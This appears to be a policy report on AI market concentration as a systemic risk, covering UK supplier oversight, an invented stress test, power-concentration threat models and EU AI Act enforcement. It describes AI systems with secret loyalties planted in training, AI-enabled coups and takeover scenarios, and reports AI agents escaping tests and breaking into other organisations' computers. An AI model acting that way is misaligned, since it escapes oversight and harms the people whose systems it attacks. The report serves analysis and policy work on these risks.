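When Schwab and colleagues surveyed the laws of twenty jurisdictions, they needed a rule for deciding when a provision about market structure counts as one about systemic risk. By market structure they mean such things as concentrated frontier capability, dependence on a few providers, and lock-in. Their rule has three conditions:

- **Severity.** The risk could impair all or part of a sector, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy.
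- **Cause.** The risk arises from the general-purpose AI that the provision governs, rather than from market structure at large.
- **Assessor.** The provision directs an identified actor to assess the risk or keep it under review. A regulator's standing commitment to do this itself is enough.

Suppose most banks in a country screen payments for fraud with one general-purpose AI model, and a fault makes it block legitimate payments. This case meets both conditions, because AI caused the harm and the harm endangers a whole sector. A storm that floods a data centre and knocks out every bank's website may do severe damage, but it doesn't qualify because general-purpose AI didn't cause it. One company's dominance of the market for recipe chatbots doesn't qualify either, because it puts no sector in danger.

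Unlike severity and cause, the requirement for an assessor is a legal matter and has no bearing on whether the danger exists. A risk is no smaller because nobody is required to monitor it, and it may well be larger. A government borrowing the test should therefore use severity and cause to decide whether it has a problem, then ask separately who is responsible for monitoring it.

Usually nobody is responsible for deciding whether concentration is a systemic risk. Among the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 21 mention cyber risks and 11 mention loss of control, but only 5 mention concentration of power. Just two provisions involve monitoring the market itself. Both come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which committed in 2024 to monitoring partnerships to understand how the market for these models is structured.

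### How concentration does harm

A shared fault is the simplest way for concentration to do damage. If ten hospitals each lose their AI service on one day in a hundred, together they lose about 36 hospital-days of service a year, whether they use one model or ten. With ten unrelated models, the outages usually fall on different days, so a hospital without service can send patients to its neighbours. The chance that all ten hospitals lose service on the same day is 0.01^10, or effectively zero. With one shared model, they all lose service together on three or four days a year, and none can take the others' patients.

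Buying from different developers doesn't guarantee that failures will be unrelated. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Developers also rent computing from the same few hyperscalers. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes an October 2025 cloud outage that hit numerous financial firms at once. A fault can also cause harm while a model appears to be working normally. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a scenario in which a security flaw in a dominant model exposes banks and government agencies to coordinated attacks.

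One advantage of concentration is that repairs can be quick. A developer that hosts its own model can correct a flaw for every user at once. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version, but thousands of separate operators then have to install it.

Withdrawal of service is deliberate, as when the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. For this risk, concentration by country matters more than concentration by company. A ministry that buys from two American developers can survive a breakdown at either one, but a single order from Washington could stop both.

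A state can also lose its supply of chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply as the United States. It modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of trade, using input-output tables. These tables record how much each industry buys from every other, so an analyst can trace a chip shortage from server makers to cloud companies and then to the businesses that rent from them. The ratio compares only the two leading states and doesn't give the size of either one's loss. But many national statistics offices publish input-output tables, so other governments could make a similar calculation. A chip shortage would probably do harm more slowly than the loss of a model, because installed chips keep working.

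Dependence becomes more serious when a state can no longer reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers when humanity might permanently lose control of its future. It argues that handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to such a loss while people keep the right to decide, have replacements available, and have institutions able to change the arrangement. A health ministry could likewise ask of an AI contract whether it could overrule the model or buy another one, and whether anyone on its staff still knows how to do the work.

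A survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority gives some grounds for concern about that last question. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought from outside, against 77% for the systems they built themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The trade body techUK replies that finance doesn't need to own its technology to be sovereign, as long as it has capability, control and choice. That principle is reasonable, and close to what Sienicki and Sienicki say about replacements, but firms that don't understand what they have bought will find it hard to exercise control or judge an alternative.

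The last mechanism is the influence a few companies gain by supplying the models that everyone uses, which poses a risk even when nothing breaks down. Their decisions about what a model will answer, whom it will serve and how it ranks information work like rules, though no legislature passed them. The 2025 report warned that a single model could influence decisions across many organisations, perhaps subtly or by accident. Releasing weights doesn't necessarily prevent this, since a company whose open model becomes the industry standard also shapes what others build. Developers can also weaken a government's rules by declining to take part. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers hadn't signed it.

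Private rule-setting fits the financial definition of systemic risk poorly, because nothing stops working. It is easier to describe as an accountability problem, at least until a small group gains lasting control, which is a much more serious danger. Of these mechanisms, a finance ministry can most easily quantify shared faults and withdrawal of service.

### How financial supervisors pick out critical suppliers

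Financial supervisors have already dealt with a similar problem, when banks came to depend on a few cloud companies before they depended on AI developers. The UK government (2022) explained why ordinary banking rules were not enough. A bank can check its own supplier, but it cannot manage on its own the risk created by hundreds of other banks using the same one. Some suppliers are also so much more powerful than their customers that a bank may struggle to get adequate information from them.

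Parliament responded in 2023 with a regime for "critical third parties". The law firm HSF Kramer summarises these as suppliers whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The finance ministry, HM Treasury, decides which companies to designate. It must consider how material a supplier's services are to essential financial activities, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Approach to Critical Third-Party Supplier Designation Published*. Regulators normally recommend candidates, but HM Treasury (2024) said it could also act without a recommendation. It expected to designate only a small number.

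Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the Bank of England and two other regulators can impose requirements on it directly. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists requirements for scenario tests, incident reports to regulators and affected firms, self-assessments, and reviews by outside experts. Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets up a comparable regime with fixed deadlines, while the British timetable is only indicative, according to the law firm Linklaters.

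The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said such suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

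None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google builds frontier models, but the Treasury designated its European cloud subsidiary, and oversight covers only specific services that the financial system relies on. Whether those include Google's models depends on how the regulators define the services. If a bank uses a model through a designated cloud company, the regulators can ask that company how it would handle an outage, but they have no equivalent power to ask a developer such as Anthropic how it would handle a fault in the model.

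Whether the Treasury should designate an AI developer now depends on how much finance relies on one, which the public figures don't fully measure. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider highly material, up from 35% in 2024, but that includes any vendor of any kind of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models, made up only 17% of uses in the 2024 survey. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, while the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). It made sense to start with cloud providers on those figures, but the figures are now two years old, and the share of respondents who rate critical outside dependencies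 as a high or severe concern is expected to rise from 40% to 63% within three years.

Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected that description. The Bank also runs a consortium with industry whose research topics include concentration among model providers, according to a Bank text carried by regalert.today. This is a reasonable first step, but it gives the Bank no power over a developer. Designating the developer as a supplier would give it that power, and the law does not limit how many suppliers can be designated. The UK hosts no frontier developer, but it has already designated American companies such as Bloomberg and BlackRock because of their services to British banks.

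### A stress test for an invented country

A supervisor deciding whom to designate needs some idea of how much damage an interruption would do. A simple stress test can give a rough answer. Take Velmark, an invented country in which three essential sectors buy AI from the same foreign developer. All the figures below are invented too. For each sector, the first day's loss is

daily output × share that needs AI × share of that AI from this developer.

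The "share that needs AI" is the proportion of output that staff couldn't produce by hand at short notice. After three days, each sector switches what it can to a substitute that covers part of the loss.

| Sector | Daily output (€m) | Needs AI | From this developer | Daily loss, days 1–3 (€m) | Substitute covers | Daily loss from day 4 (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and payments | 60 | 20% | 50% | 6.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
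| Hospitals | 80 | 10% | 75% | 6.0 | 25% | 4.5 |
| Public administration | 50 | 12% | 50% | 3.0 | 50% | 1.5 |

A three-day outage costs Velmark €45 million, at €15 million a day. A 30-day withdrawal costs about €272 million: the same €45 million for the first three days, plus €8.4 million for each of the other 27.

To decide whether that is systemic, Velmark needs a threshold, and it should choose one before seeing the results. Suppose it counts an interruption as systemic if any essential sector loses more than 5% of its output for more than a week. The three-day outage is too short to qualify. In the 30-day case, banking loses 10% of its output at first but only 4% once the substitute is running, so it doesn't meet the threshold. Hospitals lose less at first, 7.5%, but their substitute is poor and they continue to lose 5.6%, which makes the interruption systemic. A ministry that looked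 only at the initial losses would have worried more about banking than hospitals.

The result also depends on Velmark's neighbours, which need substitutes too when a large developer stops serving the whole region. If the replacement suppliers can provide only half of what Velmark planned, the loss from day 4 onward rises to €11.7 million a day. Banking then loses 7% of its output and also crosses the threshold, and the total loss over 30 days reaches about €361 million.

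Velmark could have its hospitals move half of their work to a second developer in advance. Their loss would then be 3.75% from the first day, below the threshold even if no substitute were available. This would protect them against a fault at one developer, but not against an export order if both developers were in the same country.

The table leaves out knock-on effects, which are central to the financial definition. If every euro of lost banking output costs shops and employers another three, the banks' share of the 30-day loss rises from €83 million to about €330 million, more than twice the direct loss in hospitals. The table also measures hospital losses in euros, when a health minister would want to know about delayed operations and deaths. It assumes that everybody notices the failure at once, so it is little help in assessing a model that keeps running and gives subtly wrong answers.

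A survey like the British one could ask firms which developer they use. Velmark's 50% for banking is deliberately harsh, since the top three model suppliers in Britain together had 44% in 2024. The share of work that needs AI is harder to establish by questionnaire, because managers may not know. A bank could find out by switching the service off for an afternoon and measuring how much work its staff complete.

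### Would more developers be safer?

Many people concerned about AI safety disagree that having more developers would remedy any danger of depending on a few, and they have good arguments. One is that a few developers are easier to watch. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its obligations, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. That would provide ten people per developer if there were ten developers, but only one for every two developers if there were two hundred.

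Competition can also make developers less careful. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. More rivals at the frontier could increase the pressure to hurry.

Misuse is the other main worry, particularly with open-weight models, which developers can't monitor or recall. The evidence of harm varies by type of misuse. The 2025 report cites several studies that found the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. In early studies of weapons risk, people with chatbots from 2023 obtained information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet. Those chatbots were far weaker than today's models, so the finding offers little reassurance now. In 2025 several developers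 added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

Critics of concentration reply that even a small number of developers may hide a great deal. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that competitive pressure gives frontier companies incentives to under-evaluate their models and under-report risks so that they can release the models sooner. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on developers' own accounts, but it doesn't show that more developers would help, since new entrants could increase the competitive pressure.

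A stronger reply comes from *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), which suggests that a few companies earning monopoly profits could build more powerful models sooner than many companies with thin margins. They could also use their buying power to secure chips and talented staff. A market with few developers might then be easier to inspect, but development might move too fast for inspectors to keep up. The argument is plausible, though the paper presents it as one possible scenario, and it is in tension with the view that competition is what makes developers rush.

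The claim that few developers are easier to oversee is also weaker for non-leading states, because it is most true for governments that have those developers on their territory. Velmark could identify every frontier developer and still be unable to make any of them answer its questions. If a developer has few rivals, it can also refuse Velmark's requests more easily, because the country's hospitals have fewer other suppliers to switch to.

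Much of the dispute comes from confusing the number of companies that build frontier models with the number of suppliers a country relies on. Velmark's hospitals can divide their work between two existing developers without creating a third or releasing any weights. The ministry could also keep a copy of an open-weight model as a fallback. This would add almost no marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what already exists, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can already download it. The ministry would still have to pay for hardware and maintenance, and accept a model some months behind the frontier.

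The disagreement is real when a government considers funding a new frontier developer or pressing existing ones to release their strongest weights. The 2025 report concluded that open weights would probably increase competition among the companies that build applications, but that their effect on concentration among developers is uncertain. Judging each release in turn by its marginal risk can also mislead a government. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but a series of such releases could end with one that nobody would have approved at the start.

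## The extreme case of a small group gaining lasting control

Some researchers worry that a few people might use AI to take control of a country, or of most of the world, and that nobody would ever be able to remove them. The losses in Velmark, by contrast, stop when the developer restores service or a substitute takes over. No such takeover has happened, so the researchers' case rests on how rulers have gained and lost power in the past and on guesses about future AI. The risk matters to non-leading states because those few people would most likely be in the United States or China, beyond the reach of other countries' courts and voters.

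*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A developer that earns enormous profits from AI would not qualify if voters could still tax it or break it up. A dictator who uses AI to find and jail his opponents has disempowered people, but he would not qualify either while a mutiny could still bring him down.

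### How a few people could get ahead

Unequal access to the best models is the most direct way for AI to give a few people an advantage. Stead and Hobbs think a gap could open gradually, as one company or country builds on a small lead. It could also open quickly, through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same even faster. Or somebody could gain control of a model overnight by hacking it or seizing it through law or force.

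Chips and data centres matter too, since a model has limited use for anyone who can't run it at scale. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

Some actors could gain an advantage even from AI that everyone has. A government with a large secret police would benefit more from a good surveillance model than its opponents would, because it already has the cameras and officers.

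Whoever gained such power could use it against others. A head of government might put AI into the police and the civil service and use it to get around the courts. A developer whose models run hospitals and ministries might dictate terms to them, and a state with a decisive military lead might neutralise other states' deterrents. Anyone who controlled the AI that people consult for news and advice would also have influence over what those people believe.

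### Why rulers need other people

No ruler has ever governed alone. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to keep paying salaries and police to arrest opponents. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Company heads similarly depend on boards and senior executives. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's wishes directly, weakening or replacing the coalition that might otherwise remove the leader.

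Political scientists often model coups as coordination games, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post by a member of EuroSafeAI. An officer deciding whether to join a plot cares mostly about what other officers will do, because it is dangerous to end up in the minority. A plotter therefore has to convince many people at the same time that the plot will succeed.

The more people a plot needs, the less likely it is that all of them will cooperate. As a rough calculation, suppose each person has a 99% chance of going along with the plot and keeping quiet, independently of the rest. The chance that everyone does so is about 0.004% (0.99^1000) for a plot that needs 1,000 people, 37% for one that needs 100, and 95% for one that needs five. Real plotters' choices are not independent, which is why large coups sometimes succeed. But replacing soldiers with machines that obey one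 person would remove most of the people who could refuse to take part.

Governments and employers have also needed ordinary people's labour, spending, military service and cooperation with the law, all of which people could withhold. A general strike, for example, works only if someone needs the strikers' labour. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone leading work on that scale has to persuade a large workforce that it is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce might not have to.

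Other limits on power could also weaken. Dictators die and their successors often change course, but a government run by AI systems could keep to a dead leader's values indefinitely. Rivals can usually overtake a badly run country or company, but perhaps not one whose lead in AI is self-sustaining. People who depended on AI for food, electricity and medicine might be unable to switch off the systems that kept their rulers in power.

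### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three risk factors for a coup:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** Developers or officials could make an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. If engineers trained military systems to obey a president regardless of the law, the president could order them to arrest the legislature.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve its users while working for somebody who had tampered with its training, much as a human spy does.
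- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or persuasion, while everybody else had to defend themselves with weaker models.

These factors can reinforce each other. Outsiders would find it harder to detect a secret loyalty if the company that planted it had much better AI than they did. 80,000 Hours adds that systems with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the later systems they help build, and that a later generation could end up running part of an army.

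A coup might not need a large force. 80,000 Hours cites cases where a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. Someone with a big enough lead in hacking could disable a country's military AI or turn it on the government. Davidson and colleagues also consider conventional coups and democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually dismantles the checks on their power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record comes entirely from a period in which every coup needed people to carry it out.

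Seizing one country would still leave most of the world outside the group's control. Davidson and colleagues suggest that somebody who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and expand from there. They compare this threat to the better-known worry that AI will seize power for itself. One large difference is that successful alignment, meaning AI that reliably does what its operators intend, would protect people from a rogue AI but give a plotter a more dependable tool.

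### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose their influence even if elections continued. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government funded by income tax has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken, even if nobody planned it. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people with AI.

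Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 55, which is roughly labour's share of GDP today according to the EuroSafeAI post, and owners of capital receive 45. With a 30% tax on both, the government collects 16.5 from workers and 13.5 from owners. Now suppose automation doubles output and cuts labour's share to 10%. The government collects 6 from workers and 54 from owners, so it depends on owners for 90% of its revenue. Its revenue has risen by 30 units, enough to compensate workers in full for the 24.5 they have lost after tax, but its budget would barely suffer if it didn't compensate them.

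The EuroSafeAI post compares such governments to rentier states, mostly oil producers, whose political record is generally poor. Norway is an exception, though it was a democracy long before it found oil.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought and co-author of the work on coups, describes a comfortable version of this outcome in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits, and voters are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe. According to Qureshi, who interviewed her, one remedy she favours is giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

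In the process of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, competition could push people out of one function after another until nobody, rich or poor, had much control. This could happen without oligarchs, so it fits the definition of extreme power concentration only if some small group ends up in control.

### When a small lead becomes a large one

A coup or a slow loss of influence would be harder to resist if one company or country had far better AI than everyone else. The leading companies and countries are close together now, so much of the risk depends on whether small leads grow.

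Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI does about as much of the thinking as people do, they expect research effort to grow much faster, enough for a century of technological progress in under ten years.

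Acceleration of this kind can change what happens to a lead. Let x be a contender's capability or wealth. Under exponential growth,

dx/dt = kx, so x(t) = x₀e^(kt).

Two contenders that start at 2 and 1 grow by the same factor, and the 2 to 1 lead stays 2 to 1 for as long as they keep growing. But suppose that doubling x makes it grow four times as fast:

dx/dt = x², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

At t = 0.4, the leader is at 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the follower is at 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67, a lead of 6 to 1. At t = 0.49, the leader is at 100 and the follower is still below 2.

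The formula gives the leader an infinite value at t = 0.5, which is impossible, so something would have to slow growth before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention slow and expensive experiments as one possible cause. The size of the lead when growth slows depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. The table below compares the contenders, which start at 2 and 1, when the leader reaches 10.

| Growth law | Follower, when the leader reaches 10 | Lead |
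|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | 7.55 | 1.3 to 1 |
| dx/dt = x | 5.00 | 2 to 1 |
| dx/dt = x^1.1 | 4.45 | 2.2 to 1 |
| dx/dt = x² | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |

Growth that is slightly faster than exponential barely widens the lead over this range. The argument holds only if the feedback is strong, and nobody knows how strong it would be. The equations also assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but in practice developers copy each other's methods and distil each other's models.

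The x² case also shows why a lag measured in months can mislead. The follower is always 0.5 units of time behind the leader. It reaches 2, where the leader began, at t = 0.5, and it reaches 10 at t = 0.9, while the leader reaches 10 at t = 0.4. But the follower is at 1 when the leader is at 2, and at only 1.67 when the leader is at 10. A government that saw rivals stay three months behind the leader year after year therefore could not conclude that they were keeping up in power.

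### Putting a probability on it

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem. Someone who saw a 50% chance of both conditions being met would put the overall chance at 11.5% or more, since the same outcome could also happen if they weren't.

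Most of the 23% involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocratic state pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. According to nonplus, these are less likely mainly because the company's home government would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

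nonplus says openly that the ranges are wide and that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model, which itself takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs. Breaking a judgement into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence about the parts. The 23% is best read as one informed person's degree of worry. The ranking of heads of government above company heads deserves more weight, because it follows from a reason that others can check.

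### Objections

In June 2026 the US government quickly ordered a leading developer, Anthropic, to cut off foreign access to its best models, and Anthropic complied. This supports the view that governments can stop companies, but a government has to notice a danger before it can act. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the companies' White House commitment of September 2026 provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. State power also offers no protection when the plotter is the head of state. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make a power grab by a company harder and one by officials easier.

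The objection that rivals will catch up has good support in current data. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other. She still considers the situation precarious, particularly if there is an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such an explosion may never come, or may fizzle out and let slower developers catch up. The leader would then have much less chance of extending its lead, but workers could still lose their bargaining power. EuroSafeAI argues that automation shifts power to the owners of capital even when many AI companies compete.

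Others expect the benefits of AI to spread. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use cheap AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for autocrats. This evidence is useful for understanding governments that still depend on their people, but less useful for the extreme case, because proof that a politician lied does little good if the politician no longer needs votes, taxes or soldiers.

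Wealth could also spread while power stayed concentrated. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people might live better than today's richest do, if those in charge allowed it. So far, some of the gains have gone to very few people. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) describes a chart by the financier Steven Rattner, which values the stakes of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 founders and employees at $433 billion after the first day of trading. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, held a total of $432 billion. That is an average of about $82 million per person, compared with $9,600 per family. The comparison is evidence against the idea that gains spread evenly by default, although one day's share price is a poor measure of lasting wealth and thousands of shareholders are not a small ruling group.

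Some people might welcome concentration because a sole developer would have no competitor to rush it, and a single dominant country would have no rival great power to fight. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but argues that competing to become that developer or country could make everyone more reckless.

### What a foreign government could see

| Development | Signs visible from abroad | What would probably stay hidden |
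|---|---|---|
| One developer or country pulls ahead | Chip shipments, new data centres, scores of released models | Models kept for internal use, and how much of the research AI does |
| Military AI answers to one person | Procurement notices, published doctrine, laws on who commands it | How the systems respond to an unlawful order |
| Somebody plants a secret loyalty | Published audits, if there are any | The loyalty itself |
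| Leaders stop needing officials | Mass dismissals in the army or civil service | Which decisions AI already makes |
| Citizens lose economic weight | Labour's share of income, sources of tax revenue | Private bargains between companies and ministers |
| AI advice favours its owners | Who owns the main AI assistants, closures of news outlets | Subtle bias in individual answers |

Most of the visible signs have innocent explanations. A developer that keeps its best model to itself may want an advantage over everyone else, or may fear that criminals would use it for hacking. A falling labour share can reflect a recession or a boom in oil prices. A foreign ministry would have more reason for alarm if several signs appeared together, for example if a government dismissed senior officers, put its military AI under the leader's personal command and took sole control of the best models within the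 same year. Open disputes are also informative, and Stead and Hobbs regard the one between Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning.

The slow loss of influence would show up in national accounts and tax statistics over several years, but a coup that relied on an AI model's secret loyalties might give no warning abroad. An embassy can report who commands the army and who has lost a job, but finding a secret loyalty would take auditors with access to the model and its training records. Even they could miss it if the developer's AI was much better than theirs.

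## Legal duties a state can place on developers abroad

Few developers would open their models and training records to a foreign government's auditors unless a law required it. A state that hosts no frontier developer can still pass such a law. Its leverage is that the developer wants permission to sell in the country, public contracts, and business from local companies that build on its models. The developer will comply only while it prefers that to leaving, so a state with a large market can demand more than a state with a small one.

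### Ways to reach a foreign company

The most direct duties are conditions on market entry, which a developer must meet to offer a model in the country, wherever it trained the model. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Framework Act of 2025 both set such conditions. The EU also requires developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before they offer a general-purpose model there, so that regulators have someone within reach to contact and fine. South Korea requires the same of large foreign companies that have no office in the country.

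A state can also set conditions as a customer. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI, suppliers fill in check sheets on conformity and testing, and the product undergoes verification before release and after any major model update. Schwab and colleagues note that this binds only companies that sell to the government.

A state can also regulate the businesses that use a developer's models instead of the developer itself. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is formally guidance, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. The guidance places no duty on the developer, although a bank that can't get answers from one supplier has a reason to try another. This approach is limited because a financial supervisor has power only over financial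 firms.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations because the rules for AI systems did not adequately cover the risks of the underlying models, according to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The added rules have two tiers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must document them and respect EU copyright law, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk and adds safety duties.

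A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer can't escape the safety duties just by keeping its training run small.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It usually learns this well before it crosses. At the rate estimated earlier for Mistral Large 4, about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day, a training run would cross 10^25 operations after 29 days, roughly halfway through. But the company would have known this when it booked the chips, so its two weeks could run out before training had properly started.

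Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but the later deadline has a limited effect because developers often replace their leading models.

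### The legal standing of the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail about what "assess and mitigate" requires of a developer. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities and civil society, is more specific. For example, a signatory must settle its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

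Signing the Code is voluntary. Schwab and colleagues point out that Article 55(2) of the Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but that only harmonised standards bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a developer is complying. European standards bodies write these standards and the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, but none exists yet for general-purpose models. CSET therefore overstated the effect of signing when it argued that the presumption gave companies a strong incentive to sign. A signatory that follows the Code has good evidence in its favour, but the AI Office can still find that it broke the law. A company that refuses to sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

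The AI Act originally let the Commission extend the Code to companies that had not signed it, by giving it general validity. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, removed that power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect".

Most leading Western developers signed the Code anyway. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers were absent. The Commission let companies adopt only part of the Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. For the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith, and to help them comply before reproaching them. That promise expired in August 2026, when the AI Office gained enforcement powers.

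### Enforcement since August 2026

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), test a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

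The Office first used the power to demand information. It sent developers formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports dozens of recipients, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than thirty. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

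In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. In September, a Commission spokesman had already warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

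Accounts of the Office's work up to early December mention no fines, recalls or compulsory model tests, though the Office may have started proceedings that it hasn't announced. Three things limit its enforcement.

The Act may not cover the incidents that caused the alarm. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face were in a test environment when they escaped. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the Act covers such models at all. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend. The exemption makes sense for a university experiment that harms nobody, but much less for a test in which a model breaks into a real company's systems, because the harm to the victim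 is the same whether or not the model has been released.

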